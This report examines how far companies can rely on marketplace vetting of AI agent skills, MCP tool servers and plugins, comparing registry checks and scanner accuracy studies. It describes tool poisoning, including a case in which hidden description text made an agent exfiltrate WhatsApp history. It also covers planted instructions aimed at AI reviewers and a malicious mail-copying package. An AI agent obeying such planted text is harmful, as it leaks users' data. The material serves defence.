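# Relying on Marketplace Vetting for AI Agent Skills, Plugins and Tool Servers

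## Agent components, their registries, and what it means to rely on vetting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by opening files, running commands and calling online services, and uses the results to choose its next step. The agent vendor, the company that makes the agent, builds in basic abilities. Third parties supply additional abilities as components, which may be skills, plugins or tool servers. Companies commonly find components through a registry, a catalogue that its operator may also call a marketplace, directory, store or hub.

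*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands of skills on community marketplaces. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits used to build tool servers, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure is a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

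Many registry operators say they check the components they list. These checks, made before and after listing, are called registry review, or vetting. A company that installs components has to decide how far registry review can replace enterprise inspection, the checks the company would otherwise make itself.

### Skills, tool servers and plugins

A skill is a folder of written instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on their form. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files. When a user asks the agent to fill in a form, the agent reads SKILL.md,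 which points to a second file on form-filling. The agent can then run a bundled Python script that extracts the form's fields.

Tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 so that any agent could connect to any tool without a custom link for each pair. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP. A local server runs on the user's machine. One example in Anthropic's quickstart guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, is Playwright, which lets the agent navigate, click and read in a browser. A remote server runs on its publisher's infrastructure, and the agent reaches it at a web address. The same guide uses the example of Sentry, a service for tracking software errors, which the user connects by adding its address and signing in through the browser.

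A reviewer can read a local server's code before it runs, but a remote server's code stays with the publisher. Even if the publisher has released the source, an outsider can't easily confirm that the server is running the released version.

A plugin is a package that installs several components at once. OpenAI's *Plugins* gives the example of docs-helper, which combines a skill for searching documentation with a connection to OpenAI's documentation server. Plugins can also contain components that are neither skills nor servers. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists hooks, which can run a shell command whenever a set event occurs, such as the agent editing a file. The model does not choose to run a hook, so a plugin whose skill and server are both harmless can still do damage through a hook.

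Some registries store the files of the servers they list, while others only link to them. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) calls the first kind centralised, with npm and Smithery as examples, and the second decentralised, with mcp.so and Pulse MCP as examples. Decentralised registries keep an index that links to files on GitHub or elsewhere, so their operators can review a listing without controlling the files it links to. Some agent vendors also run their own registries. Anthropic's quickstart guide, for example, directs readers who want more servers to the Anthropic Directory.

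Mandatory review was once the norm. Li and colleagues recount that ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, had to pass automated and human checks before reaching the store. The plugins' code ran on the providers' servers. MCP was introduced without mandatory review, and users typically install servers straight from source repositories. The major community marketplaces for skills don't require a security review either. Neither the MCP standard nor the skills standard requires registries to review anything, so each operator decides what its review covers.

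### What installation grants

Installing a component adds its text to the agent's context, which is the text the model works from, and lets its code or tools use the user's access.

Under the Agent Skills format, an agent loads the text of its skills in stages. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It loads a skill's full instructions when it selects that skill as relevant, and any further files only as needed. Claude Code similarly loads the tool names and instructions of MCP servers into every session. Some text from each component is therefore in the model's context even during unrelated tasks.

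The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers uses the example of a filesystem server, which lets an agent read, create and move files in folders the user lists in a configuration file. But the server runs with the permissions of the user's account, and the guide warns that it can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The folder list therefore protects the user only to the extent that the server's code enforces it. A remote server lacks this access to the user's machine. It works with the data the agent sends it and the account rights the user granted at sign-in.

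Scripts inside a skill run with different privileges in different agents. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code now offers optional isolation modes. When a script runs, the model receives its output but not its source code, so the agent is unlikely to notice anything else the script did.

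Approval prompts limit some of this. Li and Gao examined four popular MCP applications in 2025 and describe a default of asking the user to confirm each tool call, along with auto-run modes that remove the prompt. For skills, Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap". The user approves a skill based on its description and whatever part of its contents they happened to read, but the approval covers every action open to the agent in all later sessions, even if the skill's content changes. Some runtimes narrow this permission, but the standard does not require them to.

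### Tool poisoning and the force of plain text

An agent's model reads a component's prose to decide what to do, so an attacker can use that prose, as well as code, to attack the agent. In an ordinary software package, the description and comments can mislead a person into running something, but the computer does not execute them.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the agent in the text that describes a tool. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated it in April 2025, according to tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026). Instructions in the tool descriptions of a malicious server, which never connected to WhatsApp itself, led the agent to read a user's WhatsApp history through a separate, trusted tool and send the messages out.

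Li and Gao trace the steps that allow this. The application collects the names, parameters and descriptions of all tools from all configured servers into one list and sends it to the model with every request. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in its parameters, and the application carries out the call without checking whether it serves the user's request. A hostile sentence in one description can thus make the model request an extra action or change how it uses a harmless tool from another server, even if there is no harmful code, in the usual sense, anywhere.

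Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database never treats data as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation, because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. Skills are also harder to review than tool descriptions, because a skill consists of instructions and the reviewer has to judge whether each one fits the skill's purpose. A tool description should not give instructions about other tools, so a reviewer can treat any such instructions as suspect.

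Established safeguards for software supply chains, such as digital signatures and records of origin, can show that a package arrived unaltered from its publisher. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) describes these methods as unable to assess what the package's text means to a model. A correctly signed skill that contains a harmful sentence therefore passes these checks.

A server's own description of its tools is no better. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a dishonest server can label a file-deleting tool read-only. The specification therefore requires applications to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged in a post on these labels that most applications treat any installed server as trusted, so they depend heavily on whatever check comes before installation.

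### Malicious and vulnerable components

A component can be harmful because it is malicious or because it is vulnerable. A malicious component is intended to do harm, either by its publisher or by an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account. A vulnerable component comes from a well-meaning publisher but has a flaw that an outsider can exploit.

Suppose a well-meant server converts documents and inserts each file's name, unchecked, into a shell command. An attacker can then run commands on the user's machine by sending the user a file with a crafted name. Security researchers call this a taint-style flaw because outside input reaches a dangerous operation unchecked. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such flaws because earlier work had dealt mainly with malicious servers. The US National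 Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also warns that flaws that allow arbitrary code execution arise easily in MCP environments.

The two kinds call for different checks. A code scanner that looks for unsafe shell commands can find the flaw in the document converter, but a poisoned description contains no code for it to match. Requiring proof of the publisher's identity may deter an attacker who wants to stay anonymous, but it doesn't prevent careless programming. A registry can therefore be good at catching one kind and poor at catching the other, and users can't tell from the word "reviewed" on a listing which kind it catches well.

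### How to measure a check

The base rate is the share of components that are harmful before any check. The miss rate is the share of harmful components that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless components that it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 components have a base rate of 2%, and the check has a miss rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
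|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

A company that installs one of the passed components has a 5 in 936 chance, or about 0.5%, of getting a harmful one, compared with 2% with no check. The remaining risk is *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)), where *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The base rate matters as much as the quality of the check. With 100 harmful components in the thousand instead of 20, the same check leaves a risk of about 2.8%.

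Although the risk from each component is small, a company that picks 50 of the 936 at random has about a 24% chance of installing at least one harmful one. Of the 64 flagged components, 49 are false alarms, and someone has to work through the alarms or get used to ignoring them.

An overall miss rate can hide whether a check is missing malicious components or vulnerable ones. Suppose 4 of the 20 harmful components are malicious and 16 are vulnerable. A check that catches 15 of the vulnerable ones and none of the malicious ones has a miss rate of 25%.

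### Degrees of reliance

In its 2025 article on skills, Anthropic advises installing them only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any from less-trusted sources. The advice doesn't specify whether being listed in a reviewed registry makes a source trusted. Companies can answer that question in three ways.

At the strongest degree of reliance, the company uses the registry's review in place of its own inspection. It allows every component the registry has passed and accepts the remaining risk, which in the example is all 5 harmful components.

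Registry review can also shorten a company's own inspection. The company skips the steps the registry has already taken, perhaps a code scan, and keeps the others, such as deciding which accounts and data the component may reach. This works only if the company knows what the registry checked. If it stops reading tool descriptions because a registry has scanned the code, it is exposed to tool poisoning.

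At the weakest degree of reliance, the company does its own full inspection and treats the registry listing as one piece of evidence among several. How much the second inspection adds depends on how different it is from the first. If the company's inspection misses 20% of harmful components, and its mistakes are unrelated to the registry's, then on average it misses 1 of the 5 harmful components that passed registry review. If the company runs the same scanner as the registry, it probably misses all 5.

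Stricter checks also cannot catch risks that arise only from combining components, because a registry reviews each component separately, without information about what else a company has installed. The Model Context Protocol project cites the software developer Simon Willison, who named three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so three components that are each acceptable alone can together supply all three abilities.

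How far a company can reasonably rely on registry review depends first on how well the review catches both malicious and vulnerable components. Whether the review is enough also depends on the company's circumstances, above all on what a component could reach if the review were wrong. Since some harmful components will get through any check, it also matters who is responsible for the damage, whether the publisher, the company that installed the component or the registry operator, particularly where that operator is also the agent's vendor.

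## What registries check before they list a component

Registry operators use "review" to describe very different procedures. One operator confirms only that the publisher controls an account or domain, while another reads the source code, builds the software itself and has a person approve each update. Most combine some of the same steps: the publisher proves its identity, automated tools scan the submission, a person may examine it, and the operator labels and lists the component.

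### Proof of the publisher's identity

The official MCP Registry, a public index of MCP servers that opened in preview in September 2025, relies almost entirely on verifying publishers' identities. According to *The State of MCP Registries*, an article by the software supply-chain security company SafeDep, publishers prove who they are through a GitHub account or a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address system that only a domain's owner can change. SafeDep's own server is listed as io.github.safedep/vet-mcp, which assures users that someone in control of SafeDep's GitHub account published the entry.

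The entry holds the server's name, a description, a version number, a link to the source repository and the details an agent needs to install the server, but not the software itself. For SafeDep's server, the installation details point to a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) hosted on GitHub. For other servers, they point to npm or PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python.

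SafeDep describes only one admission check, proof of identity, and criticizes the amount of "unchecked data" in the registry. It counted 1,691 distinct packages behind roughly 64.7 million server entries and blames publishers whose build systems repeatedly submit the same server. The 64.7 million figure seems too high to be a count of real submissions, but duplication on anything like that scale means nobody reviews entries individually.

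Control of an account also reveals little about the publisher's intentions, since an attacker can open a GitHub account too. The attacker can then choose a name one letter away from a popular server's name, which is called typosquatting. SafeDep says this is still a problem in the registry, and it wants others to build curated "sub-registries" that start with the official entries and add security checks.

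Anthropic asks for less proof in its Connectors Directory, which lists remote MCP servers, or "connectors", for all its Claude products. According to Anthropic's documentation, publishers need not prove that they own a domain, and only the open MCP Registry requires this. Any customer on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, but on Team and Enterprise plans only an account owner can. The publisher enters a company name, a website and a contact, and states whether the service behind the connector is its own, a partner's or a third party's.

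Anthropic's Software Directory Policy requires developers to verify that they own or control every domain their software connects to. Developers don't have to submit proof, so Anthropic relies mainly on their word. It checks ownership in one narrower case. Publishers can list web addresses that their connector may open without asking the user, and Anthropic's submission guide says reviewers will remove any address the publisher doesn't own.

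ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, is open to any signed-in user. Every skill or plugin there belongs to a person or an organisation. A plugin's name can start with a scope that identifies its owner, as in @openclaw/whatsapp. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing on ClawHub*, the server rejects a release when its scope doesn't match the owner under which the user is publishing. If the rule always held, only OpenClaw could publish a plugin whose name starts with @openclaw/.

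### Scope squatting on ClawHub

In June 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found 23 plugins on ClawHub that broke this rule. Their names began with @openclaw/ or @clawhub/, but they belonged to 15 accounts with no connection to either project. HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes* reports that all 23 ran code inside the agent's environment. Several could make payments on their own, run git commands on the host machine, export the agent's configuration or connect to outside services. ClawHub listed 1,508 plugins at the time, and 557 of them had scoped names.

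ClawHub's publishing guidelines already contained the rule, but HEAL Security reports that the registry enforced it inconsistently. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the operator had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published. Most likely, the check applied to new names while older packages kept theirs.

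ClawHub's scanner flagged six of the 23 plugins as suspicious and passed the other 17, including @openclaw/security-gate, a plugin for security reviews. The clean verdicts may well have been right about the plugins' contents, because Manifold read all 23 by hand and found no malicious code. But the plugins were deceptive about who had published them, which a scan of the contents does not establish. Manifold was concerned that any of these publishers could add harmful behaviour in a later update, after the official-looking name had attracted users.

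Some of the publishers may not have meant to deceive anyone. Two accounts held five of the plugins each, and 13 accounts held one each. Plugins such as @openclaw/zulip and @openclaw/wework appear from their names to connect to chat services, and their authors may have thought the scope meant "made for OpenClaw". Either way, a user who assumes from the scope that OpenClaw published these plugins is wrong.

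Manifold reported the problem on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins. ClawHub also added a procedure for name disputes. According to OpenClaw's page on the procedure, organisations can ask staff to review a name that appears misleading or that someone else has claimed, and staff can then reserve, transfer, rename or hide it. The procedure helps only if the rightful owner notices the misuse and complains. HEAL Security therefore advises developers to compare a listing's publishing account with the organisation's known contributors before they install anything.

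### Automated scanning

OpenClaw began scanning all ClawHub skills in February 2026, after researchers had found hundreds of malicious ones. According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw originally computed a digital fingerprint of each skill and looked for it in the database of VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. If there was no match, OpenClaw sent the skill to VirusTotal's Code Insight tool for analysis. It automatically approved skills judged benign, added a warning to those judged suspicious, and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. OpenClaw also said it would rescan every active skill daily, but cautioned that a cleverly hidden instruction to the agent might still get through.

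By the end of May the procedure had become more elaborate. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe three kinds of scanner that examine different things:

- Static analysis searches the submitted files for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands, access to credentials, passwords left in the text and installation from untrusted sources.
- VirusTotal runs the files past about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services.
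- SkillSpector, a tool from the chip maker NVIDIA, combines fixed rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared abilities. It reports risks such as tool poisoning, data theft and excessive permissions.

The account comes from insiders, since its authors work at NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation.

Antivirus engines work best on malicious programs, but most skills contain no program. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of 67,453 skills, about 10% included code files and about 80% contained only SKILL.md. SkillSpector can assess prose, but its findings often reflect how much damage a skill could do and give little evidence of malicious intent. The three scanners rarely flag the same skills, so the operator needs a way to combine their results.

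A system called ClawScan gives a language model the scanners' results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and the model returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. In the snapshot the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main test as coherence, meaning that the name, description, permissions and contents should fit what a user would reasonably expect. A skill that converts dates should therefore not ask for access to the user's account, though one that publishes blog posts may.

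The coherence test suits skills better than a search for known malware does, because it can find problems in plain text. But it judges the package as submitted, and Koc and colleagues acknowledge that none of the scanners fully observes what happens when an agent runs a skill. A script that downloads its harmful part a week after installation may therefore look harmless. Koc and colleagues also describe a final step in which the operator would sign approved skills, but it was only a proposal.

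A language model that reviews components can be manipulated, because it reads text that the publisher wrote. Docker (2025) planned for this in its MCP Catalog, a collection of MCP servers packaged as containers. Two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine the code of every new local server and every proposed update. Docker assumes that a malicious publisher might take control of these agents through instructions in a code comment or a file name, so it runs them in isolated containers with a read-only copy of the code, no direct internet access and no passwords or keys. Docker collects only a written report and a list of risk labels from them. These restrictions limit the damage a hijacked agent could do, but the agent could still write a favourable report, so a person or another system has to judge the report.

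Docker uses agents to examine how a server behaves, which conventional scanners for known flaws in dependencies do not do. It cites postmark-mcp, a package that impersonated a genuine email tool and had one added line that copied outgoing messages to an attacker. By December 2025 the agents had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. The catalogue may not have received a malicious server, so this result doesn't show whether the agents would recognise one.

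Anthropic's scan of connectors has less material to work with. Its ten-step submission portal does not collect source code. The portal reads the list of tools from the running server and flags any tool that lacks a title or a label marking it as read-only or destructive. The publisher confirms having tried every tool and agrees to seven policy statements on subjects such as prompt injection (hostile instructions in the material an agent reads), financial transactions and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic then scans the submission for policy compliance and, by default, lists it.

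A scan of this kind can enforce only some of the policy's rules. The policy bans hidden or encoded instructions, requires descriptions to match what a tool does, and forbids tools to push Claude into calling other software that the user did not ask for. A scanner that reads tool descriptions can look for hidden text and for instructions about other tools, so it has a fair chance of catching crude tool poisoning. It can't check from outside whether software collects only the data it needs, as the policy also requires, because that collection happens on the publisher's own machines.

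Anthropic's plugin catalogues need stricter screening than the connector directory because they carry components that can run on the user's own machine. The connector directory no longer accepts standalone local MCP servers and doesn't take skill submissions, so publishers have to bundle both into plugins. Anthropic's guide to plugins describes two catalogues. The company chooses what goes into the official marketplace, which is available in Claude Code from the start. Outside submissions go to a community marketplace, where each plugin must pass "automated validation and safety screening". The guide doesn't list the tests, but it warns that Anthropic doesn't control the software inside plugins and can't verify that it works as intended.

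Anthropic also sells a scan outside its public catalogues, as a feature of its Enterprise plans. According to *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews third-party skills and plugins for malicious content whenever someone uploads or edits one. A company can apply the scan to its own plugin marketplace.

### Human review

Anthropic gives some connectors a second, slower review in which a person functionally tests each tool. Publishers can't apply for it. An automated process picks the listings that look most useful to Claude users, and a reviewer then emails the publisher to ask for test access. A risky connector that few people need may therefore never reach a human reviewer.

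The functional test is good evidence that a tool does its advertised job but weak evidence about its security, at least for a remote server, because the reviewer can see only the server's answers. A calendar connector that returned the right appointments would pass even if it also sent every appointment to an advertiser.

At Docker, people use AI reports to decide whether to approve an update. A critical finding blocks the update automatically, a high or medium finding produces a warning, and a low one lets the check pass. In December 2025, Docker said its staff were still reading the reports, but that it intended to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. A company that relies on the catalogue because a person approves each update should ask whether a person still does.

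ClawHub admits components based on an automated scan, and its staff step in mainly when something goes wrong. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report malicious or misleading listings. Staff can hide a listing, hold it for review or ban the account, and they can lift a hold if the scanner was wrong. They don't accept reports about vulnerabilities in a third party's own code, and users have to send those to the publisher instead. Reporting is therefore of little use when a well-meaning publisher has stopped maintaining a vulnerable component.

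### What the labels mean

The same sort of reassuring mark can refer to a component's quality, its contents or its origin, depending on the registry.

Anthropic labels connectors "Verified", "Community" or "Custom". For "Verified" connectors, which have a checkmark, Anthropic tested the tools for quality and compatibility and found that the connector met the directory policy at the time. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Anthropic screened "Community" connectors before listing them but did not review them in depth, and Claude displays a reminder of this before the user connects. Users add "Custom" connectors themselves by entering an address, and Anthropic has not reviewed these. The label affects how the directory displays a connector and whether some interface features are available, but once connected, a Community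 connector's tools have the same access as any other connector's.

ClawHub labels each component according to what its audit found. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings before installing, "Warn" means there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means nobody should install the component. A separate risk level shows how much power the component would have if it worked as intended, so a skill for publishing posts could get "Review" and medium risk with nothing wrong with it. The page omits low-confidence findings, so the audit may have flagged possible problems in a "Pass" component that users can't see.

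These verdicts can be hard to interpret. In April 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a skill that explains how to write OpenClaw plugins as suspicious, with medium confidence, although its summary described the skill as coherent and legitimate. The concern was that the skill taught agents to build plugins with extensive privileges, and the audit recommended that a person check whatever the skill produced. A company that blocked every component rated suspicious would lose this skill, and a company that allowed them all would have to read each summary.

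Docker marks each server with an icon that shows whether it comes from a "known publisher", such as Amazon's cloud division AWS, or from the community. Docker reviews the code in both cases, so the icon doesn't show how carefully anyone examined a server.

### Listing and hosting

A check covers the software a company installs only if it is the same software the registry operator examined. This depends on who hosts the code.

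| Registry | Operator | Checks before listing | What the label means | Who hosts the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Model Context Protocol project | Control of a GitHub account or domain | No review label; the name shows which account or domain published the entry | npm, PyPI, container registries |
| ClawHub | OpenClaw | Owner and scope; static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector; verdict by a language model | "Pass": no visible issue above low risk | ClawHub |
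| Connectors Directory, Community | Anthropic | Automated scan for policy compliance | Screened, not reviewed in depth | The publisher |
| Connectors Directory, Verified | Anthropic | The same scan, then a person's functional test of each tool | Tested for quality and compatibility; no security audit | The publisher |
| Official plugin marketplace | Anthropic | Selection at Anthropic's discretion | Curated by Anthropic | Git repositories |
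| Community plugin marketplace | Anthropic | Automated validation and safety screening | Passed the screening | Git repositories, one fixed commit per plugin |
| Docker MCP Catalog (local servers) | Docker | Fixed commit; AI review of the code; human decision | Known publisher or community | Docker, which builds the software itself |

Docker offers the strongest link between review and installation. Each entry for a local server must name one exact commit. Docker builds the container image from that commit and signs the image. A user can read the commit's identifier from the image and check the signature. When the publisher releases new code, an automated job proposes the change and the review starts again.

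ClawHub stores the release itself and hides it from search and installation until the checks finish. At installation, OpenClaw's software compares a newer-format plugin package with the fingerprint ClawHub recorded. This comparison protects against a file altered in transit but does not show whether the scan was right.

Anthropic's community marketplace also pins each plugin to one commit. A pinned plugin can still contain the address of a remote MCP server, and the pin fixes the address but not the software running there. For connectors and the official MCP Registry, the reviewed or registered entry is separate from the running software, which the publisher controls.

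A listing also brings a component to people who were not looking for it. Claude suggests connectors in conversation when they seem relevant to a user's task, and every connector in the directory is eligible. Claude can therefore recommend a Community connector that has passed only the automated scan. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner, or on Enterprise another authorised member, must add a directory connector for the organisation before other members can use it, so the company can apply a stricter rule than Anthropic's at that step.

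## How often automated scanners agree and how often they are wrong

Most registry labels rest on automated scans, so their usefulness depends on how often the scans are wrong. Measuring that directly requires skills whose true status is already known, and such collections are small and recent. Several groups began with the easier question of whether different scanners flag the same skills. When two scanners disagree about a skill, either one is wrong or they check for different things. Nearly all of this work concerns skills, so the figures may not apply to tool servers or plugins.

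### Agreement among ClawHub's scanners

Koc and colleagues compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners as of 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious, and as not flagged if the result was missing or out of date. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the 67,453 skills, static analysis 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the total, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

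Two scanners that rarely flag anything will agree on most skills just by passing them, so a simple percentage of agreement can make them look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of skills on which two scanners give the same answer, and *c* is the share expected if each flagged skills at random at its own rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The published counts imply that VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same answer on 87.4% of skills. Chance alone would give 86.7%, so kappa is about 0.05. Across the three pairs of scanners, kappa ranged from 0.045 to 0.082.

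Scanners that examine different things can disagree even when each works as designed. One ClawHub skill, scald/granola, copies a user's meeting notes to local files with the user's existing login token, and says so openly. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because the skill handles sensitive data with real authority, while ClawScan, which gives the final verdict, rated it clean because the behaviour fits the stated purpose. An antivirus engine has nothing to find in such a skill. ClawHub's verdicts show the same split across the whole registry:

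| Scanner | Flagged among 41,743 "clean" skills | Flagged among 25,504 "suspicious" skills | Flagged among 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector accounts for most of the flags on suspicious skills but flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the scanners examining different material, mainly bundled files for VirusTotal and instructions for SkillSpector.

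These verdicts are ClawHub's own, and nobody checked them by hand for the published dataset. ClawScan draws on the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's high share among the malicious skills may partly reflect the weight its result carries in the verdict. SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models, so they may miss the same problems. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, and the verdicts on those were based on the skills' origin and moderation history. The study is good evidence that the scanners disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

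### The same skills under different scanners

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from four registries (ClawHub, GitHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory) and compared the scanners in use there with two tools they ran themselves. The share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% for the security company Socket's scanner on Skills.sh to 41.93% for OpenClaw's own scanner on ClawHub.

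Results from the two tools that the researchers ran on both registries suggest that differences in skill quality explain little of the gap in failure rates. Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from Cisco, failed 16.74% of the ClawHub skills and 14.04% of the Skills.sh skills, while an analysis based on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 failed 38.8% and 27.28%. Because the ClawHub rate more than doubled between tools, a registry's published failure rate probably depends more on its choice of scanner than on its skills.

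Five scanners all examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one of them flagged 8,402 skills, close to a third. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

Even a single scanner's flag rate can change within months. In data gathered around March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal failed 36.20% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. In Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May, the figure was 7.75%. The number of flagged skills had grown only from 4,421 to 5,225, while the registry had roughly quadrupled. The two groups may have counted different parts of VirusTotal's output, or the operator may have changed how it used the service. Neither group addresses the gap.

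### Reading the surrounding repository

Most skills outside ClawHub sit in a GitHub repository with other code and documentation, which the scanners generally don't examine. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when the rest of the repository was considered. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skill and repository from the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as high-risk, and could download 2,887 of the pairs. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code to judge whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.

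Only 15 of the 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. The researchers conclude that scanners greatly overstate the danger when they assess a skill alone. This is plausible for many flags, since a skill that reads cloud credentials looks malicious on its own but ordinary inside a project for managing cloud servers.

But the figure of 15 depends on the judgement of a language model that was given little of each project, at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can also write a convincing introduction and some matching code. To test the result, two of them checked a random sample of 20 repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both reviewers judged the other 18 benign. With no malicious case among 18, the true share could still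 be as high as about 15% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be more than 400 of the 2,887.

The study also re-examined only skills that two tools had both flagged. It did not check any that the scanners had passed, so its results are evidence about false alarms but leave the miss rate unknown.

### Tests on skills with known answers

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error by running six scanners on seven collections of labelled skills. Registries use four of the scanners, and the other two come from the wider community. The paper gives the total as 1,147 skills, but the collections it lists add up to 1,477. About 240 of the malicious skills came from real registries, and researchers built the other 640 or so to carry known attacks.

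Skill-vetter, a community tool that has a coding agent follow a written checklist, performed best overall. With Alibaba's language model Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, the best of those that registries use, missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged more benign ones (17.8%).

Scanners' results varied greatly with the language model they used. On one collection of real malicious skills, AI-Infra-Guard, a tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that ClawHub had adopted by then, had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a scanner misses malicious skills or flags benign ones. If a registry names its scanner but not the model, users lack much of the information they need to judge it.

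The choice of benign skills matters as much. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a separate test of Cisco's scanner in which the version without a language model caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. With a small language model added, it flagged 40 of the 60 and caught fewer malicious skills. In *SkillSentry* (2026), the scanners that rely on language models or agents flagged between 42.85% and 53.68% of the benign skills in the public test collection SkillTrustBench. *SkillSentry* introduces a rival scanner, which is a reason to choose a hard test, but its figures are close to those in *The Devil Wears Markdown*.

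Developers who test their own tools report far better results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduced SkillTrustBench and reports that AI-Infra-Guard achieved an F1 score above 0.98 on it with the strongest models. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner, SkillFortify, caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 benign ones. However, the benign skills were generated for the test, and the paper acknowledges that real skills, which routinely start other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

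Tests that use clearly malicious skills also leave out less clear cases. Yang and colleagues sorted the real skills by intent and harm, then removed those they called "risky", meaning well-intentioned but potentially harmful, and those whose intent they couldn't determine, because the scanners don't separate these categories. The low miss rates therefore apply to malicious skills, not to the vulnerable ones that careless publishers produce.

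*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) came closer to that middle ground. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills that raised a definite concern a person ought to review, a standard that covers much that is not malicious. The scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills that deserved a flag, so they missed about 39% to 78%. These rates apply to a pool of 276 older skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, and they may differ for the rest of ClawHub. But they are much worse than the 5% to 7% miss rates of the best scanners on malicious skills, and a company that cares about careless publishers as well as malicious ones should probably expect miss rates nearer the 39% to 78% range.

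### Why scanners go wrong

Yang and colleagues read the scanners' findings to learn where the errors came from. Many false alarms arose because a scanner flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed that operation. Others came from treating an unintentional weakness or a documentation gap as an attack, or from keyword rules that mistook harmless uses of the word "ignore" for attempts to override the agent's instructions.

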